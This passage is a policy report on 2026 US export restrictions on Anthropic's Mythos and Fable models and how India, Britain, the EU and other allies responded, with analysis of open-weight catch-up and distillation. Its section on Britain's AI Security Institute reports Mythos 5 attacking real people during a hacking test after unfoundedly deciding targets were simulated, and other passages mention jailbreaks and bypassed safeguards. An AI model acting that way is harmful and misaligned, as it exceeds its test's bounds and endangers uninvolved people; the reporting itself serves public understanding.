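Fable 5 returned to India on July 1, but the government still could not use Mythos 5. At a cybersecurity summit that week, Krishnan said India was in talks with the United States about joining Glasswing and would not wait for the talks to finish. On July 13 he said access involved "a formal process that is currently being negotiated," according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

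*India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) attributed the delay to export restrictions that Washington had kept on Mythos 5. In mid-July, Krishnan also called export restrictions a hurdle. But Lutnick had withdrawn the license requirement for both models on June 30. India was probably waiting for the informal clearance that Anthropic was still seeking for its foreign partners.

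To the Indian government, the two could look much the same, except that informal clearance had no deadlines. India was negotiating a process with no published rules.

### CERT-In's test environment

While the talks continued, CERT-In set up a "sandbox," a closed environment for testing software, where staff used other AI models to find and fix flaws in code. Krishnan called the work a "dry run" to get people and procedures ready for Mythos. He encouraged government departments to set aside at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity.

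In May, before the cutoff, CERT-In was already testing Aadhaar and government login systems, while Infosys and TCS were patching their software with Claude Opus 4.7. That month, Takshashila Institution's *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) recommended a task force on the threat that frontier models pose to critical infrastructure. The sandbox served part of that purpose, at least for the software CERT-In chose to test.

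Krishnan's best-known claim about the substitutes is a figure of 60 to 70%, but reports disagree about what it measures. Gupta quotes him as saying at the July summit that the other models were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos." According to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), he said at the same summit that existing models could carry out 60 to 70% of the testing exercise. The July 13 report, like Gupta, applies the figure to the models' capabilities.

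Suppose Mythos would find 100 serious flaws in the passport system. If other models can do 65% of the testing exercise, they might scan all the code and draft routine patches but miss most of the 100 flaws, because those are hard to find. If they are 65% as capable as Mythos, they might find 65. The 65% might also be their score relative to Mythos's on a benchmark that has little to do with passport software.

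Krishnan did not say in these reports which models CERT-In was using, who made the estimate or how. If the agency had never used Mythos, it could not have tested the models against each other, so the figure probably came from published results or officials' judgment.

Published results vary widely by task. Mozilla's experience with Firefox would put Opus 4.6 below 10% of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's tests on the code in Amazon's report would put Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 level with Fable. Krishnan's figure is therefore best read as a rough claim that CERT-In could do useful work without waiting. It doesn't measure how many dangerous flaws the agency was missing.

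### CERT-In gets Mythos

On November 3, MeitY sources told the news agency PTI that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos and would start experimenting with it. They expected the process to be slow, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem," according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). In its summary, the newspaper adds that CERT-In was using limited datasets in an isolated environment, but the sources quoted in the article don't mention either.

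Their caution would make sense if CERT-In was sending government code to an American server. Officials had worried since May about data leaving the country. The reports don't say whether India got the domestic hosting it had asked for.

The news came more than four months after Krishnan's talks in Washington, but only four weeks after Anthropic opened Mythos to applications, including from government testing teams. CERT-In may simply have applied, or it may have gained access through Glasswing or an agreement between the two governments. Only such an agreement would be good evidence that Krishnan's diplomacy had worked.

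What private firms and government bodies could use at each stage is partly a matter of inference:

| Period in 2026 | Private firms in India | Indian government bodies | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | No reported access to Mythos; Infosys and TCS used Opus 4.7 | No Mythos; CERT-In tested public systems by other means | Which models CERT-In used |
| June 2 to 12 | A few admitted to Glasswing; Fable 5 open to all from June 9 | Reports conflict | The names, and whether anyone had started using Mythos |
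| June 12 to 30 | No Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | No Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Whether any partner still had Mythos Preview |
| July to October | Fable 5 from July 1; could apply for Mythos 5.1 from October 6 | CERT-In used other models while MeitY sought Mythos | When admitted firms got Mythos 5 |
| November | Could apply for Mythos | CERT-In had Mythos | CERT-In's version and terms, and whether US officials approved it |

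### Money for models and computing

The cutoff also prompted a review of India's own AI program. Within days the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to identify gaps in the country's AI strategy, according to Kumar (2026) in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Upstox's *Govt reviewing IndiaAI Mission amid concerns over access to advanced AI models* relayed a report that officials were reassessing how much money the program needed. Open Source For You's *India’s MeitY Bets On Open-Source AI To Defy Global Tech Restrictions* reported that in early July a MeitY official described a strategy of responding to American restrictions by funding 20 Indian models and using more open-source ones.

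Most of the known funding predates the dispute. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion at the time, and set aside 44% of it for computing. By late 2025 the mission had assembled about 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for AI. Its initial goal was 10,000.

That total is large for a public program but small for frontier models. Even if all its GPUs were as fast as H100s, the mission would have slightly fewer than the 2025 rule would have allowed a single approved company in one country in early 2025. BIS had set that allowance to stay behind the frontier. The mission also has to share its chips among startups and researchers.

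Bhandari (2026) objects in *Build, Not Buy* that India bought this capacity and did not learn to make it. An Indian model trained on imported chips still depends on foreign suppliers, and the United States has controlled chip exports for much longer than it has controlled access to models. The purchase still gives India some independence, because chips already in an Indian data center keep working if Washington changes its policy, whereas India could lose access to a model on an American server.

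### Reassurance, dependence or a reason to build

Krishnan publicly treated the Washington talks as a success. Fable's return six days later is weak evidence of that, because Anthropic restored the model worldwide and India's standing as a trusted partner made no visible difference. CERT-In's access to Mythos is better evidence because that model remained restricted, but the access came late and it is not known how CERT-In got it.

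Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not settle for "discretionary access" and should seek the same tier as allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the firm AI&Beyond, warned that case-by-case decisions could turn access into a bargaining tool between the two countries. Published criteria would have helped India in its July negotiations, but not on June 12, because Lutnick's order exempted no country, not even close allies.

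The order is strong evidence of India's dependence, because India had not provoked it and could not stop it. According to Outlook Business, NITI Aayog member Abhay Karandikar said the order reinforced the need for self-reliance. Kapoor and Zutshi concluded that any country could lose access to frontier AI at any moment.

Bhandari adds that the episode was a warning to Indians who had expected their large market to earn them preferential access. He argues that India lacked the safety institutes, testing frameworks and secure infrastructure that might have brought it access earlier. Britain's experience suggests that such institutions may bring access sooner without protecting users from losing it. Its AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview well before any Indian organization, but British users lost Fable on the same evening as Indian ones.

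Indians who agreed about India's dependence disagreed about what to build. Aakrit Vaish, founder of the AI investment platform Activate, told Singh that the cutoff "completely changes things" and planned to encourage his companies to rely less on a few frontier developers. Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and Tata Group chairman N. Chandrasekaran have argued for concentrating on applications, according to Outlook Business. Bhandari would look for a part of the supply chain that other countries will need, such as advanced chip packaging, so that India has something to withhold in return.

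A domestic frontier model would be the most complete answer to the June order, but probably the slowest. Chaudhuri wrote in May that, as far as anyone knew, every company able to build such a model was American, and that comparable Chinese models might be seven to 18 months behind. He thought it would be close to reckless to use a closed Chinese model to look for weaknesses in Indian systems, given the two countries' disputed and heavily militarized border.

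Open Chinese models are a more practical fallback, because an Indian company can run them on its own computers and nobody abroad can shut them off. By July, companies were increasingly evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen, partly because these models cost less. Bindra cautioned that Washington might see widespread adoption as a political signal. Companies that switch may stay with the Chinese models, because going back would require new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification.

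The government's most useful precaution so far may be CERT-In's sandbox, which lets the agency keep testing software if it loses Mythos again. But if the sandbox's models are American and run on American servers, as Opus 4.7 did for Infosys and TCS, Commerce could block access to them too with another letter.

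## How other allied countries responded

The June order treated America's closest allies the same as India. Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy all lost access despite sharing intelligence with the United States, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). Some had more to lose than others. Britain's government had tested both models before their release, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only just become a Glasswing partner.

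Fable 5 returned to all of these countries on July 1. Much less is known about Mythos:

| Country or body | Mythos before June 12 | Mythos 5 after the order |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Institute was testing it again in July |
| EU members | Partners in at least seven countries, including France, Germany and Italy | Dates unpublished |
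| ENISA | Named as a partner on June 2 | Began testing it in September |
| Japan | Some partners; its three largest banks expected access | Dates unpublished |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix and, for a time, SK Telecom | Dates unpublished |
| Canada | Some partners, not publicly named | Dates unpublished |
| NATO | Named as a partner on June 2 | Unknown |

Lutnick's letter did not name the older model, Mythos Preview, and some early testers could still use it a week later, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. The two that confirmed this, Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, are American. ENISA was cut off. The letter's wording doesn't explain the difference, so either ENISA had never received the preview or Anthropic was more careful with foreign partners than it had to be.

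### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Sandle of Reuters in an August interview that AISI could test almost every Western frontier model before release, and that only the United States had similar access. A minister told the House of Lords on June 16 that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

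The June letter made no exception for government testers, even though officials were worried about a jailbreak and AISI had already made some progress toward a universal one. Anthropic would have needed a license to let AISI's staff use either model, because most of them are foreign persons under US law and the letter covered anyone in London anyway.

AISI had regained access to Mythos 5 by July, when the model caused a security incident there. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that during a hacking test, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.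 Models from other developers behaved similarly. American officials would presumably want to know this too, which is a good argument for letting a foreign institute test American models.

Two months later, AISI's access became uncertain again. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organizations had received it, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was reportedly the first major model a developer had withheld from AISI before launch. The British government avoided criticizing Anthropic. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only the previous week.

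The Next Web suggested that the next launch would show whether this was a one-off decision. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model."

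That is possible, since AISI could have tested earlier models after the Americans had finished but before release. It would also fit President Trump's executive order of June 2, which lets the US government see a model before "other trusted partners" do. But British officials apparently had not expected to wait.

In October the White House backed down after lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that the White House was behind that decision too, though Anthropic had given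 no public explanation when the story broke.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued in September that this left the institute with "no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Narayan had told Sandle that Britain would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public.

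A law would help if a developer were unwilling to share a model with AISI. It would help less if the developer were willing but the US government objected, because Anthropic can't give AISI a model that the Commerce Department has forbidden it to export. Britain could then keep the model off its own market, but AISI still could not test it.

### Britain's lobbying and spending

British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office first tried to regain access by lobbying Washington for an exemption from the June order, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Administration officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone, which Commerce did on June 30.

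British companies had less access to lose than AISI did. In April the government was negotiating supervised early use of Mythos for British firms, especially in finance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). It is unclear whether any received it before June 12. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, was more concerned that companies building products on American models would fall a step behind their competitors if such cutoffs became frequent.

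Ministers also pointed to the £1.6 billion they were spending on "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Britain controls:

- **£500 million** for British AI companies, through a sovereign AI fund. Its investments include the AI developers Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine.
- **£1.1 billion** for an AI hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips.

The minister presented these figures to the Lords four days after the order, so the order is very unlikely to have prompted the spending. The minister said Britain should develop technologies that "no one else can do without," which would give it some leverage if another country threatened to cut it off. Building a British rival to Mythos was not the main purpose of the money.

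Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, said it could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars." The minister promised only to raise the idea with her department. A model that cheap might be a useful backup for public services but would be unlikely to match Mythos at finding software flaws.

British companies were more ambitious. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that a coalition including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model." Thales UK belongs to a French company, so the project would not be entirely British.

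On June 23 a peer asked what talks the government had held with other countries to secure reliable access to important AI. According to Hansard, the minister cited the hardware plan and the fund and did not mention any agreement with the US.

Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer that summer, gave Narayan a seat in the Cabinet, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In October the government planned to make operators of critical infrastructure report more AI-related security breaches, and to use frontier AI to defend government departments against cyberattacks. If Britain buys American models for this defence, it will depend on them more than it did in June.

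### The European Union and ENISA

The European Commission said on June 14 that US controls "should not be discriminatory," according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Later that month, the Commission sought a promise of future access.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reports that the EU joined Pax Silica in late June after France dropped its objections. The EU had received informal guarantees that it would not have to copy US export controls on chips, such as those affecting the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, but he did not get even an informal promise. India's Krishnan, by contrast, returned from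 Washington with a spoken assurance.

Leaders had also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme at the G7 summit in France that month. French President Emmanuel Macron met Amodei there, but RUSI reports that European leaders did not discuss the June order when they met Trump and the heads of AI companies. Reiners writes that US controls on frontier models "have only tightened since then." That overlooks the order's withdrawal on June 30, though the September request about AISI supports the claim.

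ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web. This was two months after the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them for that purpose. Britain has no such legal power, yet its AISI had access to Mythos months before ENISA did. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The same worry may have delayed ENISA's access, although ENISA is a separate body that wanted the model for cybersecurity.

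The Commission was also working on alternatives. Its European Technological Sovereignty Package includes an open-source strategy and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand Europe's computing infrastructure. Officials must have been preparing the package long before June 12. The News International also reported that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies, but only a week after the order, neither country had had time to replace its suppliers.

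### Japan, South Korea, Canada and NATO

Japan had perhaps the clearest American promise, from Bessent in May, but the order issued three weeks later did not exempt it. South Korea had well-known companies in Glasswing, but SK Telecom spent June denying an allegation that it had links to China. Neither country's partners have a public date for regaining access. It is unclear whether NATO ever used the model.

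In April, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain would cooperate with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Britain planned to publish advice in July on testing models. By October, Canada and the EU were preparing a broad partnership agreement, which Reiners sees partly as a way to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI.

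Canada also belongs to the Five Eyes. On September 9, Anthropic said it wanted to give the group all its tools. About two weeks later, the White House was asking Anthropic to withhold its newest model from Britain, another member.

### Contracts, guarantees and open models

A foreign customer might try to protect itself by writing continuity of service into its contract. Microsoft made a similar public promise in 2025, when it said it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. But a contract can't authorize a company to break US export law, and a lawsuit may take too long. Commerce lifted the June order before a court had ruled on Legion's case.

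A University of Surrey paper on the June cutoff recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. It also advises mid-sized countries to invest only in AI capabilities they can afford and to keep paying for basic cybersecurity. The first recommendation is sensible, but the EU had already asked for such a guarantee and failed to get one. Unless allies offer something in return, Washington has little reason to give up a power it may want to use again.

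Customers who have a copy of an open-weight model can use it without Washington's agreement. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A European bank that suddenly lost access to its American model could therefore switch to one roughly half a year behind. This might be enough to patch ordinary flaws, but the bank would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a newer model.

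Security officials may also distrust Chinese models even when they run on local computers. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese models, which was part of his case for a British one.

### Are the cutoffs driving allies away?

Critics of the US approach say that unpredictable cutoffs will push allies to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones. The five Democratic senators made this argument in their August letter to the administration (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They noted that a Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order. They also described a company that turned to a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because American models refused to help.

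These examples are weak evidence of how allies responded. A share price reflects what investors expect, not which models governments buy, and the company investigating the break-in had a problem with the models' safeguards, not with export controls. The founders and government advisers in *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow* (Tarre, 2026) expected the June cutoff to have lasting effects, but they spoke only days after it ended.

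The opposing argument is that allies have no equal substitute for American models and benefit when Washington keeps dangerous capabilities away from attackers. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 supports the second point, because the model was dangerous even in the hands of expert testers. Reiners argues that Europeans' fear of a "kill switch" is overblown. He calls the June order a "kneejerk response" with the only tool officials had, and says Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies than shutting off its own companies' services. City AM reported that officials had wanted to force the models offline, not to target Britain or Europe.

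That account convincingly explains June but not September, when the White House specifically asked companies to withhold models from foreign partners, including an allied government's testing institute. Officials did not cite a new jailbreak. Earlier that month, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute had warned that any British AI strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious," because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal shows that an ally can regain access by lobbying, though Britain has no guarantee against another request.

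Most of what allied governments did after the June order suggests that they still wanted American models. Britain lobbied for access twice, the EU joined Pax Silica without the guarantee it wanted, and ENISA accepted a model that Anthropic had already superseded. Allied governments were also funding alternatives, but much of that spending began before June, and none of the projects had publicly produced a substitute for Mythos by December.

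Allied governments show even less sign of turning to China. European governments were becoming more suspicious of Chinese technology, and in October France and Germany were pushing for a trade tool that could close whole markets to Chinese goods. Companies may still choose Chinese open models, which are much cheaper to run. Reiners thinks the models' appeal "may prove irresistible" and that Washington could reduce it by guaranteeing Europeans access to US models. But Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who had been guarded with India, dismissed Europe's pursuit of technological independence as backward and counterproductive, and did not address why Europeans wanted it.

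## Whether limiting foreign access delays misuse

Limits on foreign access burden allies, and supporters justify the limits mainly as a way to delay harm. The length of the delay depends on how soon attackers can get a model that is nearly as good elsewhere.

### The case for limits

Supporters of limits can argue that a restricted model's lead is useful even if it is temporary. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If banks, hospitals and software makers have it several months before criminals do, they can use that time to fix many of the flaws. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, describes a "limited window" for doing this.

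Supporters also worry that Chinese companies will get access through subsidiaries or resellers in third countries. A license requirement for every country, like the one in the June order, closes these routes, at least in theory.

Another advantage of remote access is that a developer can end it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) adds that a developer with private weights can watch for misuse, strengthen safeguards and ban users, but permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights.

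### How soon others caught up

On June 2, ten days before the order, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. That range began on December 2.

The first serious foreign rival to the US models appeared after about ten weeks, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by practicing in controlled environments. It gave the model to selected security partners and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them.

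Six weeks later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived." The researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a rival is unsafe, and another estimate puts GLM-5.3 further behind closed models. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models available in January or February, before Mythos Preview was released.

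The evidence is better for a later Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was still well behind the leading American models in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while those models did so in 20 on average. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November.

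On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in attacks on three simulated networks, which had stronger defenses than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Five months after Commerce put Mythos 5 under export control, anyone could download a model that did about as well in these tests.

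Anthropic's forecast was therefore roughly right, and if anything slightly overestimated how long this would take. It is less clear that "many" companies had such models by December, because the best public evidence covers only OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot.

Researchers usually measure the lag between closed and open models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the time between them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates. The most recent, published on December 3, is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

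| Measured by | Date | Abilities tested | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

A four-month lag can still be a large difference in ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compare the gap between open and closed models in May to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen.

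The price of a given ability also falls quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. If the same were true of hacking, an attack that costs $1,000 to develop today would cost about $280 in six months and $77 in a year. Attackers who can now afford to target only large banks could soon afford to target small clinics as well.

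### What a few months buy

Suppose an American developer gives a new model to vetted defenders and makes everyone else wait three months:

- **June 1:** The defenders start using the model.
- **July 1:** They find a serious flaw in a program that a hospital uses.
- **August 15:** The program's maintainers publish a fix.
- **September 1:** The developer releases the model to everyone, including attackers.
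- **October 1:** The hospital installs the fix.
- **November 1:** A foreign company publishes an open model that is just as capable.

If the developer had released the model to everyone on June 1, attackers could have used it against the hospital for four months. The restriction cuts that to one month. Extending it to November 1 would protect the hospital completely, but a longer extension would achieve little because attackers could use the open model instead.

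Attackers can also study the fix itself to find the flaw. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If attackers could do the same here with an older model, the hospital would be exposed from August 15, whatever happened to the new model.

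Many real flaws take longer to fix than the one in this example. In Project Glasswing's first eight weeks, maintainers fixed 97 of the 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. At that pace, they would fix roughly 260 in five months. They probably got faster as they received more reports and better tools, but a head start helps much less if most repairs come after it ends.

The June order took Mythos 5 from defenders too, for at least two weeks, so it didn't create this kind of head start. The order may have kept attackers from exploiting Fable while Anthropic improved its safeguards. But open models kept improving, so defenders lost nearly a tenth of the roughly five months they had before an open model matched Mythos 5.

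### Distillation and false accounts

Limits on foreign access could delay misuse longer if they also slowed the companies trying to catch up. Some of those companies use distillation, which means asking a stronger model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This requires enough access to ask the questions, but not the stronger model's weights.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic can see its own records, but it competes with these companies and outsiders can't check its findings.

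The evidence that particular later models were distilled is weaker. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Similar answers can be a sign of distillation but can also come from shared training data.

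The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if its developer, Moonshot, could copy Claude's ordinary coding skills but safeguards kept it from seeing many working attacks. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 a few months later, even though Moonshot had no authorized access to Mythos 5. Z.ai's practice environments are another way to develop these skills. Blocking distillation would probably slow Chinese companies down, but it wouldn't stop them.

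The fraudulent accounts are a good reason to put more effort into monitoring than into nationality checks. Anthropic already barred users in China, and people used those accounts to get around the ban. A stricter nationality rule would have little effect unless Anthropic also verified people's documents, and even then a company could pay Americans to open accounts. Monitoring can detect thousands of accounts sending coordinated queries, regardless of their owners' nationality. It detects distillation only after the model has given some answers, but distillation requires many answers, so catching it partway still helps.

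### American companies and Chinese models

Chinese open models have also become popular in the United States. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting them because they were cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

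The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Companies that switched to an American open model would currently get a weaker one. Raschka puts the best of them, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

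The price difference can be large. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro shared with Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost 28 cents and Opus cost $12.50.

The chairs' findings show that Chinese models are good enough for everyday commercial work. Criminals and foreign companies that lost access to Claude could use them too. The findings don't show that the June order pushed companies toward Chinese models, because price and quality would explain the same choice.

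### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States once tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners in a similar way. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. Netscape therefore made a version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for export. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version in about eight days.

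US export controls on strong encryption did little to stop people determined to get it. The program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Americans could legally export the source code of a newer version in printed books, which volunteers then scanned. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

Export controls on encryption probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption, since most people relied on whatever came with their software. The delay was somewhat useful to American intelligence agencies. But companies often didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so Americans also had fewer strong products to choose from. The National Research Council pointed this out in 1996 and recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them. In January 2000, the Commerce Department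 allowed companies to export most retail encryption of any strength after a technical review.

Many browsers and servers still supported the weak encryption made for export after the controls ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force them to use it for connections that were meant to be secure.

In both cases, foreigners could develop substitutes and Americans lost access to useful tools. The comparison is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Anyone with a copy of PGP could use it forever, whereas Anthropic could shut off Mythos 5 in an evening. A small team could also write a good encryption program, but building a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which the United States also controls. Limits on hosted models should therefore lose their effect more slowly than the encryption controls did. Open models are much more like PGP, because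 nobody can recall them after release.

There is also a stronger reason to accept some delay with a model like Mythos than with encryption, because the model can help its user break into a hospital's computer systems. Encryption can hide crimes, but it mainly protects the people who use it.

### The security experts' letter

Network defenders made the best-known argument that the June order helped attackers. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), addressed to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It had over 40 signatories on the evening of June 14, and AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reported more than 100 two days later.

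The signatories asked Lutnick to lift the order. They argued that checking a chosen piece of code for flaws is a basic part of writing secure software, and that other models could reproduce what Amazon had found. They also warned that Chinese open models were only months behind and that China's government might privately have better ones. They disagreed about whether to regulate AI at all, but asked that any rules be based on scientific tests, go through democratic rulemaking and give companies time to fix problems.

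Stamos told Axios for *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable could produce a "proof of concept," code that demonstrates a flaw, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. This supports returning Fable to the public, but it is a weaker argument for lifting the restrictions on Mythos, which the letter also requested.

The signatories' two main claims conflict. If Mythos is not uniquely good at finding flaws, defenders lose little by switching to another model, but if it is much better, keeping it from attackers is worth more. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders follow the rules and attackers don't, which is the best way to reconcile the claims. A bank would stop using Fable when ordered to, while a criminal could turn to a stolen account or a Chinese model.

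Lutnick and Cairncross do not appear to have replied publicly. The closest thing to an official answer was the anonymous claim that six companies had found a much more serious workaround. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned the administration's motives, telling CyberScoop that it had weakened other export controls and made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic."

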